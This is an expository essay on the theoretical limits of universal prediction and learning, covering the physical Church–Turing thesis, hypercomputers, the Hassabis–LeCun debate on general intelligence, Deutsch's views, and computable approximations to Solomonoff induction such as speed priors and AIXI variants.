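Limits on memory are harder to avoid, but they may take a very long time to have any effect. Strictly speaking, a device with fixed memory cannot learn even the list of all binary words in order of length. But a learner only has to keep track of its place in the list to predict it, so with 10⁹⁰ bits it would not run out of memory until it had seen about 2 to the power of 10⁹⁰ symbols.

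### Forms of the physical Church–Turing thesis

If the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, no device can compute anything that a Turing machine can't, though it may compute faster. *Physical Computability Theses* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2020) distinguishes three forms of the thesis. The modest form holds that every function a physical computing system computes is Turing computable. Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, proposed a thesis of this kind in 1980. The bold form holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any chosen accuracy, whether or not the system computes anything. Copeland and Shagrir base it on proposals that David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram made independently in 1985.

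The super-bold form adds that a Turing machine can answer every question about a system's behaviour, including questions about its entire future. A machine might be able to calculate where the planets will be on any given date, but not whether they will stay within some distance of each other forever.

The modest form determines what kind of learner anyone could build, and the bold form bears on what kinds of source that learner could encounter. Copeland and Shagrir regard all three forms as open empirical hypotheses.

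Gandy tried to prove his thesis from general assumptions about how machines divide into parts and how causes work. He stated four idealised physical principles and showed that any machine satisfying them is equivalent to some Turing machine. *Physical computation* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2007) asks whether these principles cover every possible physical machine, as Gandy suggested. *Zuse’s Thesis, Gandy’s Thesis, and Penrose’s Thesis* argues that his proof fails.

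Chance is a problem for the bold form. Church showed in 1940 that an infinite, genuinely random sequence is uncomputable, so a process that tossed a fair coin forever would produce a sequence that no Turing machine could. Copeland and Shagrir consider it an open question whether such processes can exist. They would not be a problem for the universal predictor, because a fair coin's probabilities are computable even though its results are not.

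Piccinini argued that if physical quantities vary continuously, most physical processes are not literally Turing computable, because the quantities have uncountably many possible values and a Turing machine can receive only countably many different inputs. Copeland and Shagrir avoid this problem by requiring only that the process can be simulated to any chosen accuracy. Even their version does not guarantee that every source is computable, since a simulation needs the system's starting state as an input. In a chaotic system, ever finer details of the starting state eventually affect what we observe. If those details are uncomputable, the observations may be too.

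### Proposals for hypercomputers

A hypercomputer is a device that computes something no Turing machine can. One way to build one would be to use a quantity with infinitely many meaningful digits. Suppose the length of a rod in metres, written in binary, had a 1 in the nth place after the point if the nth program halts and a 0 if it does not. Anyone who could measure the rod exactly would have a halting oracle. But each place stands for half the length of the one before. The 33rd stands for about the width of an atom, and the 116th for less than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. Measuring a length that small would require a quantum theory of gravity, which nobody has.

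Bekenstein's bound leads to the same conclusion more generally, since an object of finite size and energy can hold only finitely many bits. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) cites a 1986 version of the Church–Turing thesis for analogue computers, which work with continuous quantities such as lengths or voltages. Under this version, a digital computer can simulate any analogue computer with finite resources.

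A design based on relativity would not need exact measurements. Clocks on different paths through spacetime can run at different rates. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, one traveller can receive signals from another's endless future within a finite time on her own clock. Itamar Pitowsky described a similar arrangement in 1987, using Fermat's last theorem, which was then unproved. A mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true orbits the Earth in a satellite under extreme acceleration, while successive generations of his students check one case after another.

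Copeland and Shagrir explain how such an arrangement could solve the halting problem much as the accelerating Turing machine does, but without any computer running faster than an ordinary one. The traveller's computer sends a program and its input to a second computer that stays behind. The second computer runs the program and sends back a signal only if the program halts. After an hour by the traveller's clock, the second computer's entire future has passed, so if no signal has arrived, the program never halts.

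István Németi and his colleagues propose using a huge, slowly rotating black hole, where the traveller falls in while the second computer stays outside. They argue that this conflicts with no accepted scientific principle. John Earman and John Norton had objected in 1993 that signals in such arrangements could gain enough energy to destroy the traveller. Another objection is that the second computer would need unlimited memory, and therefore unlimited matter and energy. According to Scott Aaronson, this seems to violate basic principles of quantum gravity. Németi's group has proposed answers to both objections.

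*Universal Limits on Computation* calculates that a computer in an accelerating universe can perform only finitely many operations. If this is right, the second computer cannot run a program forever, and the lack of a signal does not show that the program would never halt. Even if the machine worked, the traveller could not send the answer back out of the black hole.

*On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) notes that existing proposals for hypercomputation all involve something infinite, such as memory, speed, precision or the number of steps. *Practical intractability* (2012) argues that any mathematically precise statement of what hypercomputation is meant to achieve conflicts with current physics, regardless of the design. This argument would leave open whether a future theory might permit hypercomputation.

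Some philosophers would exclude hypercomputers by definition. Piccinini counts a physical process as useful computation only if people could build a system that carries it out. Schmitz (2023), in *On Epistemically Useful Physical Computation*, objects that this is circular without further assumptions, because we cannot know what people could build until we know which physical processes are possible. A working hypercomputer would also be hard to recognise. Any finite list of correct answers could have come from a Turing machine with those answers built in, so the case for calling a device a hypercomputer would depend on the physical theory behind it.

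Quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary computers on some problems, such as factoring, but they are not hypercomputers, because a Turing machine can compute anything they can. It can simulate a quantum computer by keeping track of the numbers that describe its state. Describing n quantum bits takes 2ⁿ numbers, so 300 quantum bits take about 10⁹⁰, which is roughly Lloyd's limit on how many bits all the matter in the observable universe could store. Nobody could ever store that many numbers, but a Turing machine has unlimited tape. If one-way puzzles exist, even a quantum computer would be too slow for universal prediction.

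### Would a halting oracle be enough?

If someone built a halting oracle, the universal predictor would become usable. To find the universal prior M(x) of a string x, we could write a program that raises its estimate toward M(x) from below and stops if the estimate passes 1/2. We could use the oracle to determine whether this program ever stops, and so whether M(x) is above 1/2. We could then test 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Ten tests would fix M(x) to within a thousandth, and more would give whatever accuracy a prediction needed.

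The case for calling a learner with an oracle universal assumes that nature contains only computable sources, and the learner's existence would undermine that assumption. If physics allows a learner to have an oracle, it presumably allows a source to have one too, and an adversarial source with the same oracle defeats the learner. So if the modest physical thesis is true, nobody can build this learner, and if the thesis is false because oracles are possible, the learner does not cover every source. The exception would be a world where learners could use oracles but sources could not, and nobody has suggested why physics should make that distinction.

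### Predictors inside the world they predict

David Wolpert found limits on prediction that do not depend on Turing machines. His 2007 paper *Physical limits of inference* starts from the fact that anything that predicts, observes or remembers the universe is also part of it. Let u be a complete history of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions of u. X(u) is the device's setup, including the question it has to answer, and Y(u) is its answer, yes or no.

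Let Γ(u) be some fact about the history u, such as the weather at noon tomorrow. A device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, some setup of the device gives the correct answer to "Is Γ(u) equal to γ?" in every history with that setup.

No device can infer everything, because none can correctly answer the question "Will you answer no?" Wolpert shows that a question about the future state of the universe can be equivalent to this one. Pierre-Simon Laplace claimed that an intellect that knew every force and position in nature could predict the whole future. Suppose we take all the states of a deterministic universe at 11 o'clock in which this intellect is answering yes, and work out what each will have become by noon. Before 11, we ask the intellect whether the state of the universe at noon will be outside that set of noon states. It will be outside exactly when the intellect answers no,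 so either answer is wrong. Adding a second intellect to handle the questions that the first cannot answer correctly doesn't solve the problem, because the two together form another device, which also has a question it cannot answer correctly.

A second theorem concerns devices that predict each other. Wolpert (2017) illustrates it with Bob and Alice in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*. We ask Bob, "Will Alice answer yes?" and at the same time ask Alice, "Will Bob answer no?" There are four possible outcomes.

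| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bob |
| Yes | No | Alice |
| No | Yes | Alice |
| No | No | Bob |

Exactly one of Bob and Alice is right each time, so their success rates over repeated trials add up to 100%, and they cannot both do better than a coin toss. The theorem assumes that however we set up one device, every setup of the other remains possible. If some connection between Bob and Alice prevented us from asking these two questions together, each might be able to infer the other's answers. In any group of devices that we can set up independently, at most one can infer the answers of all the others.

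These theorems hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and even for devices that have halting oracles or can send signals faster than light. They also hold if the device answers after the event, or if its program already contains the correct answer. The obstacle is that the right answer depends on the learner's own answer, so more information or computing power would not remove it. Putnam's adversary creates the same dependence, but here the adversary does not have to be a computer program.

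The theorems rule out a learner that can infer every fact about its own universe. Wolpert acknowledges that this often does not matter, because we usually want to know particular facts, and for any fact that can vary there is some possible device that infers it. The theorems do not prevent a learner from forecasting eclipses, since its forecasts do not affect the Moon's motion. Two traders who each try to anticipate the other are in much the same position as Bob and Alice. The idea of a universal learner could be kept by not counting such cases as learnable, but this would exclude some facts about other people who are trying to predict the learner.

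## What the human example shows

People are subject to all the limits described so far, yet they have learned thousands of languages, worked out the ages of stars and built aircraft. Some researchers take this as proof that a learner can be general without being universal. Others think people are specialists who cannot see how much they miss. The AI researchers Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, argued about this in public in December 2025.

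### Hassabis against LeCun

LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because people use the term for human intelligence, which is highly specialised. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. But he wrote that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data) as "approximate Turing Machines".

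Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues published a longer version of his case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They consider two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can already do many different things, such as plan a journey, use tools and reason about abstract ideas. The other is that a person can train for any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They regard both reasons as circular, because people who say "any task" are thinking of the tasks that humans can manage.

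Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. LeCun attributes this to people not having enough memory to search through many possible continuations. Hassabis was more impressed that humans had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

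Chess provides little evidence about what people can learn in theory. Carlsen is limited by speed and memory, as Hassabis had already conceded. With unlimited time and paper, Carlsen could carry out the chess program's instructions by hand and play exactly as well as it does.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a learner with finite energy cannot be general, because dividing that energy among infinitely many tasks would leave almost none for each. This would be a problem for a learner that had to prepare for every task in advance, but someone who can learn any language does not have to study all of them.

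In an earlier interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun gave an example more directly about learning. Suppose a surgeon cut the million or so fibres of a baby's optic nerve and reconnected them in a random order. The brain would receive the same information as before, but LeCun is certain that the child would never see as well as other people. Cells in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, and after the operation, neighbouring cells would no longer receive neighbouring points of the image.

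This is only a thought experiment, but if LeCun is right, the brain would miss a pattern that a computer could find. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a program could compare the roughly 500 billion pairs of fibres and work out which fibres carry signals from neighbouring points.

LeCun thinks our intelligence seems general to us because we cannot imagine the many patterns we are not equipped to notice. He compares this to a container of gas. We can measure its pressure and temperature, but we know almost nothing about the motion of each molecule, and we call the energy of that motion heat. The molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that we cannot perceive.

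There may be patterns that humans cannot detect, but a pattern is not evidence of anything until somebody finds it. Ciphers are a better example because we know the pattern exists. But if a cipher is secure, no efficient learner can find its pattern, so ciphers do not show that humans are unusually specialised.

### Counting functions

Goldfeder and colleagues write that humans can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems" because their memory, time and attention are finite. LeCun explained the reasoning in the earlier interview. Suppose a learner receives n inputs, each either 0 or 1, and has to answer yes or no. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of inputs. A Boolean function assigns one of the two answers to each combination, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions.

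| Inputs | Combinations of inputs | Boolean functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰⁸ |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | a number with 315,653 digits |

If each of the million fibres in an optic nerve is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions from their inputs to a single on-or-off output. In the interview, LeCun gives the number as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of input combinations. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions, and LeCun concludes that we are "ridiculously specialized".

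The same calculation applies to every physical learner. A memory of B bits can be in only 2^B states, so it can represent at most 2^B functions. To have room for any function of n inputs, a learner needs 2ⁿ bits. If a brain can store 10¹⁵ bits, it has room for any function of up to 49 inputs. Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the observable universe could store 10⁹⁰ bits, which is enough for 298 inputs. Both limits are far below a million inputs, so the calculation does not show that humans are more specialised than any other learner.

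Most of these functions also probably contain nothing to learn. A function of ten inputs can be written out as a table of 1,024 bits, and fewer than one in a million such tables has a description more than 20 bits shorter than itself. Suppose a learner sees 1,000 entries from a typical table and must predict the other 24. About 17 million functions agree with the entries shown, and for each missing entry, half of them give 1 and half give 0.

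A person can still learn such a function by copying out the whole table, which fits on a page. No learner can do better, because no shorter rule exists. Even the universal predictor would be wrong about half the time on its first pass through the table. So failing to generalise from such a table does not make a learner less general.

LeCun compared his point to Kolmogorov complexity, under which almost every string is random. But some functions with short descriptions may still be impossible for people to learn. The scrambled optic nerve and simple random-number programs may be examples. Such examples support LeCun's view much better than the count does, but nobody knows how common they are.

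### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch had been defending human generality for years before Hassabis's post. A *Physics Today* review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* describes its theme as the universality of reason and its unlimited ability to solve problems when used to seek explanations.

In an article on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch takes the universality of computation to imply that a program could emulate everything physical objects do, in as much detail as we like. This is close to the bold form of the physical Church–Turing thesis. Since the brain is a physical object, he infers that artificial general intelligence must be possible.

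In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies the same principle in the other direction. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. A human brain can therefore think anything that an artificial intelligence can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove for both.

The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees. He thinks some ideas may be beyond us, as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, even if beings elsewhere understand them. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch replies that if those beings have a special organ for such ideas, it must be a kind of computer, so we could build a device that did the same job and connect it to our brains. He likewise argues that if someone were born without the part of the brain responsible for love, an artificial part that sent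 the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals would make that person able to love.

On the software side, Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that all new knowledge comes from guessing explanations and criticising them. In his view, every thinking being, human or not, must create knowledge in fundamentally this way. He considers Bayesian updating insufficient because it can only adjust or choose between guesses that somebody has already made.

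### From running programs to learning them

Computational universality concerns which programs a machine can run. A laptop with no software is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory, but it won't learn French until somebody installs a suitable program. A learner has to find that program, or something equivalent, from experience.

Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. Yet no ape has learned quantum mechanics from its own experience. If he is right, an ape's brain can run far more programs than it can learn.

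Putnam's diagonal argument applies to Hassabis's claim about learning. If a brain is a Turing machine, it learns by a fixed program, so an adversary can generate a computable sequence that the brain would never learn to predict, however much time, memory and data it had.

A weaker version of the claim holds if we assume that somebody supplies the right program. A person who is told the program behind a sequence can follow it with pencil and paper and predict every symbol. Much human learning does depend on teachers and books, but somebody had to discover what they teach, so this assumption cannot explain how humanity as a whole could learn everything.

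We could instead consider only patterns that a machine can compute within some fixed time limit. The work of Bārzdiņš and the Blums implies that one computable predictor can learn all of these, and a person with enough paper could carry out its instructions. This is probably the best argument that humans are general in Hassabis's sense. It depends on the patterns falling within the limit and on the learner being able to wait, perhaps for longer than the universe has existed.

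The claim might also mean only that, for every computable pattern, some possible brain would learn it. This is true, but it concerns many brains, each suited to different patterns. Kelly and colleagues offered Putnam the same defence of human scientists.

Deutsch can avoid the diagonal argument more directly, because he is concerned with explanation, not prediction. A person could understand that the adversary does the opposite of whatever she expects and still never predict its behavior. But his conclusion requires that people can guess every good explanation, given enough time, and the universality of their hardware does not guarantee this. Deutsch writes that for a true artificial general intelligence, nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think, except by running it, but an idea may be out of reach even if nobody can prove that it is.

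The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* includes further objections. One participant wrote that with an endless notebook and endless time he could probably compute A(5,5), a value of the Ackermann function far too large to write out, but he would not understand the result because he could not relate it to anything else he knew. Another pointed out that a true universal machine has infinite memory and can be given any program. Humans have finite memory and cannot erase and reload their brains, so some ways of thinking may be fixed.

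Deutsch usually answers worries about memory by saying that people use tools, and he quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The first critic replied that the understanding would then belong to the person and the pencil together. The critic agreed that he could understand anything if engineers gradually added better hardware to his brain, but he doubted that his future self could explain it to him as he is now.

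Patel cited a national survey in which between 21% and 24% of American adults could not do basic tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, apart from those with brain damage, but they might first have to learn much of the culture that physicists take for granted. He gave the example of relatives who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. This shows that people can learn more than they choose to, though nearly every child learns a language.

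The history of science does not settle the matter either. People have explained many things that once seemed incomprehensible, but if there were ideas that no human could have, nobody would have noticed their absence. This makes it hard to test both Deutsch's claim and LeCun's claim about blind spots.

### Degrees of generality

Much of the disagreement disappears if generality is a matter of degree. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

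Υ(π) = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights come from the universal prior, applied to environments instead of sources, so simple environments count most. AIXI has the highest possible score, because it maximises the same weighted sum of rewards. The score depends on the choice of universal machine.

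On this measure, humans fall between universal and narrow. They do well in many environments but score lower where they miss a simple pattern, such as the output of a short program that generates pseudorandom numbers. Legg and Hutter thought human intelligence "far too limited" to define intelligence, so they agree with LeCun about how limited people are, but they reject his view that generality is a meaningless idea.

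Goldfeder and colleagues object that no agent with finite resources could perform strongly across so many environments. This is a reason not to make the maximum score an engineering goal, but a scale can be useful even if no agent reaches the top. Their more serious objection is that the measure is hard to turn into a test, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged such practical problems. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score because K is uncomputable.

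In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. His definition accounts for the range of tasks, how difficult it is to generalise to them, and how much knowledge and experience the system started with. Suppose two players reach the same standard at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. Legg and Hutter's formula scores their final performance equally, but Chollet's approach rates the first player more highly.

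Magnus Carlsen may be better at learning chess than the programs that play it, even though they beat him. Those programs usually rely either on knowledge that programmers built in or on millions of practice games. Carlsen reached his level with far fewer games and a brain that did not evolve for chess.

Chollet agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. But he thinks researchers should measure progress against human intelligence, because it is the kind they understand and want to reproduce. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to measure how quickly a system can learn useful tasks, including ones humans cannot do. They do not define "useful", and say their argument does not depend on the definition.

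### Whether the mind is a machine

Hassabis and Deutsch both assume that brains compute. If brains do not, human learning might escape the diagonal argument. Kashtan (2020), in *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, traces the idea that human minds are not machines back to Descartes, who thought that animals were. Descartes argued that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to suit the meaning of what people said to it. Kashtan suggests that the machines Descartes knew may have limited his view. Earlier thinkers had similarly doubted that animals could be machines, because the machines they knew did not move by themselves.

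Kashtan also criticises the argument that the mind must be a machine because everything in nature is. He considers it too easy, since it does not explain how any mental ability works. Deutsch argues in much the same way from the universality of computation, and he admits that nobody yet knows how the brain does what it does.

The best-known modern argument against mechanism uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent set of axioms that a machine can list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G, about whole numbers, that is true exactly when the axioms do not prove it. If the axioms proved G, they would also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. Since the axioms are consistent, they do not prove G, so G is true.

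The philosopher John Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (in books published in 1989 and 1994) argued that human mathematicians can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, although the machine working from the axioms cannot prove it. Since the same applies to every such machine, they concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mathematician.

The usual reply is that the reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the axioms are consistent. The machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the axioms are consistent. This may be easy for the axioms of arithmetic, but a set of axioms that captured everything a human mathematician could prove might be too complicated for anyone to check. People also make mistakes about consistency. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, believed that his axioms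 were sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

Another reply concerns what diagonal arguments can prove. As Kashtan notes, Cantor proved that every list of real numbers leaves one out, but not that some real number is missing from every list. Similarly, each set of axioms has a sentence that it cannot prove. A machine with that sentence as an extra axiom proves it at once, but then there is another sentence that this machine cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose would have to show that a human can always go one step further than any machine, and the theorem is not about humans.

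The philosopher Stewart Shapiro doubts that the theorem could refute mechanism, because applying it requires imagining mathematicians who live forever and never make mistakes. He thinks no plausible version of mechanism is precise enough for the theorem to refute. Kashtan thinks this offers mechanists little comfort, since they would want their view to survive because it is right rather than vague.

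Penrose went on to suggest that some physical process in the brain is uncomputable, which would make the brain a hypercomputer. No experiment has found such a process. Even if one did, it would not follow that people could learn every computable pattern, because the Gödel argument is about proving theorems. If nature contained uncomputable processes, it might also contain uncomputable patterns that people could not learn.

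Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in 2022 that an algorithm can never find genuinely new affordances, the opportunities for action that surroundings offer, as living things do. A screwdriver can turn a screw, but it can also open a tin of paint, prop up a window or scratch a message on a wall. Nobody could list all such uses in advance, they argue, because new ones depend on an organism's goals and situation. An algorithm, in their view, can only work with the possibilities that its programmers defined.

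One reply is that a fixed program can produce possibilities its programmers never thought of. A very short program can print every finite string of letters, including a description of every use of a screwdriver anyone will ever write. The program cannot identify which descriptions are useful, but people also have to find that out by trial and error. A simpler explanation than uncomputability for the lack of a complete list is that "use" has no exact definition.

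The argument also conflicts with the bold form of the physical Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a Turing machine could simulate a person in a room with a screwdriver. The simulated person would find the same uses for the screwdriver as a real person. To avoid this conclusion, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman need either to show that living things do something no Turing machine can simulate, or to explain why a simulated discovery would not be real.

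## Is approximating an uncomputable ideal enough?

Advocates of the universal predictor accept that no machine can run it, but still consider it useful. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems" (quoted in Sterkenburg). On this view, learners should come closer to the standard as computers get faster. Critics answer that any learner we can build lacks the property that made the standard attractive.

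The most direct approximation is a bounded version of the universal prior. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) defines one that counts only programs of up to L bits, stops each one after s steps, and ignores all output after the nth symbol. A machine can calculate this bounded prior, and its values rise towards those of the universal prior as L, s and n grow. But there are more than 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, too many to run them all, so researchers have looked for better ways to allocate computing time.

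### Trading program length against running time

In 1973 Levin described a way to search through programs without getting stuck on one that never stops. It works on problems whose solutions a machine can check, such as finding a guest list that satisfies every condition. In round k, the search runs every program of length l ≤ k bits for 2^(k−l) steps, so each extra bit halves a program's time. If no program is the beginning of another, the whole round takes at most 2ᵏ steps. So if a program of l bits finds and checks a solution in t steps, the search succeeds within 4 × 2ˡ × t steps.

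Suppose a 20-bit program solves a problem in 1,024 steps. The search first allows it that many steps in round 30, and the first 30 rounds together take at most 2³¹ steps, or about two billion. A computer that performs a billion steps a second can run them in about two seconds. With the same running time, a 50-bit program could take 73 years to find, and a 100-bit program could take about 80 quadrillion years.

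The factor 2ˡ does not grow with the size of the problem, so if some program finds guest lists in polynomial time, Levin's search does too, even if nobody knows which program that is. For a 1,000-bit program, however, the factor would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Hutter used a similar idea in 2000 for a bounted version of AIXI, called AIXItl. It considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps to choose an action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Since a program could overestimate its reward, AIXItl uses only programs that it can prove never do so. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. However, each action takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps, or about 10³³ for l = 100 and t = 1,000, in addition to the initial search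 for proofs.

A speed prior gives a program less weight the longer it takes to run. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. In a version that Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter analysed in 2016, a program of l bits that takes t steps to print the data has a weight of 2⁻ˡ/t, so doubling its running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. Together, all the programs that take more than T steps contribute at most 1/T, so a machine can calculate the prior to any accuracy by running programs for long enough.

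This affects predictions less than one might expect. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in n² steps. The speed prior gives those symbols a value of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰/n², so its total log loss is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits. For a million symbols, this bound is about 140 bits, compared with 100 for the universal predictor.

Filan, Leike and Hutter proved that their speed prior predicts well on any source whose probabilities a machine can estimate in polynomial time. For Schmidhuber's original speed prior, they could show this only for deterministic sources. Their general method for computing their own prior takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2ⁿ) steps for n symbols, and they proved that no polynomial-time method exists for either prior. Speed priors thus keep a guarantee, but for a smaller class of sources than the universal prior does. This guarantee follows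 from what the speed prior itself dominates and does not depend on the universal prior.

Statisticians have methods that need less computation, such as the minimum description length principle, which chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Legg notes that one can view it as a computable approximation to Solomonoff's theory, but that it needs considerably more data and that its generality depends on the compression method it uses.

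### Learners modelled on the ideal

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the best-known approximation of AIXI. It replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with a mixture of models in which the next symbol depends only on a limited number of recent symbols. That number can vary with what the recent symbols are, so each model corresponds to a tree of possible recent histories. There are 458,330 such trees with a depth of up to five, and the number grows extremely fast with depth. Context tree weighting mixes all of them exactly while updating only a few numbers per symbol. To choose an action, the agent simulates a sample of possible futures instead of examining every one.

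Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes and games, including simplified poker, and noughts and crosses against a random opponent. The agent started without the rules. It reached nearly optimal play on most of these tasks, but noughts and crosses took it hundreds of thousands of moves. In a version of Pac-Man that hid most of the maze, it improved but stayed well short of optimal play.

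These results show that a mixture of predictors combined with planning can work. They provide little evidence about universal prediction because, as Grau-Moya and colleagues point out, context tree weighting is universal only for sources with a limited memory. It could never fully learn Putnam's example of a sequence with a 1 at every prime-numbered position.

Grau-Moya and colleagues instead trained neural networks on the output of random programs. They designed a small universal machine with seven instructions, ran each program for up to 1,000 steps, and kept at most 256 symbols of output. They trained each network on about 64 million sequences. A network that minimises its average log loss on such data must make the same predictions as the Bayesian mixture of the programs. In principle, a trained network can therefore predict without searching through programs.

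Every type of network achieved a lower log loss than a benchmark based on the length of the program behind each sequence. The universal predictor's loss is also below this benchmark, because the benchmark counts a single program while the universal prior adds up all the programs that print the sequence. The result therefore does not show that the networks did better than the universal predictor. A separate test used sources with limited memory, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, matched it after training on such sources.

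Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on 15 unfamiliar tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But Transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. This is a serious weakness in an approximation to the universal predictor, whose main guarantee concerns the long run. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks imitate its universality.

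*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) raises a further doubt about such results. A network can predict well without weighting programs as Solomonoff's prior does. Much of its success may come from statistical regularities, such as some symbols being more common than others.

### How much a small error can cost

Real networks have limited capacity and imperfect training. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, named the effect of this as an open problem. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, give a partial answer. Suppose we draw sources at random according to their weights in the universal prior, and a predictor's average total log loss exceeds the ideal's by at most η bits. Its average total squared error then exceeds the ideal's by at most about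 0.7η. On a particular source of complexity K, however, the excess can be on the order of η × 2ᴷ. (Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they say they checked.)

Such failures barely affect the average when they follow a rare opening. Suppose an opening has a probability of 2⁻³⁰ under the ideal, or about one in a billion, and a predictor copies the ideal everywhere except after this opening, where it gives both symbols a probability of 1/2 for the next N steps. This adds at most N/2³⁰ bits to its average loss. If η is 0.01, N can be more than ten million. On a sequence with this opening, the predictor then makes ten million useless predictions, even if a 30-bit program generates the sequence and the ideal would guess wrongly at most about 30 times.

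No computable predictor can stay within a fixed η of the ideal forever. Li and Teng's theorem implies that such a predictor would have finite total error on every computable source. It would then learn every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument shows is impossible. So the theorem is useful for a computable predictor only over a fixed number of symbols, such as the 256 on which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks.

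### Two machines and ten zeros

The universal prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and this matters most when there is little data. For example, we can build two machines, A and B, from any universal machine U that gives ten 0s in a row a probability of 1/10. If the first bit of the input is a 1, both run the rest of the input on U. If the first bit is a 0, A prints 0s forever, while B prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. Both machines are universal, because each can run any program for U with one extra bit at the start.

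After ten 0s, the two machines give opposite predictions. On A, ten 0s have a probability of 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.55. Eleven 0s have a probability of at least 0.5, since half of all inputs start with a 0. A therefore gives another 0 a probability of at least 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. By the same calculation, B gives a 1 the same minimum probability.

If the next symbol is a 0, it rules out B's special program, and from then on B predicts exactly as U does. We could just as well have built B to print a million 0s before the 1s, so that the disagreement would come after a million symbols. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) calls machines like A "natural" and machines like B "gruesome", and notes that the theory gives no reason to prefer the natural ones.

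Advocates reply that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so their predictions converge with probability 1 on data from any computable source. Neth accepts this reply for the sake of argument. He also accepts the reply that an uncomputable ideal may be worth approximating, but he argues that advocates cannot use both together.

The convergence argument requires that neither prior rules out anything the other allows. Computable approximations need not meet this condition. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives a probability of zero to some computable sequence, but that sequence can differ from prior to prior. Suppose one approximation gives some weight to the sequence that an adversary constructs against another. On that sequence, the first approximation eventually gives each correct symbol a probability near 1, while the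 second never gives it a probability above 1/2, so their predictions never converge even though the data are the same.

We could allow only approximations that rule out the same possibilities. They would then converge, but Neth points out that each would have to exclude some computable sequences in advance. This assumes more about the world than that it is computable, which Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid.

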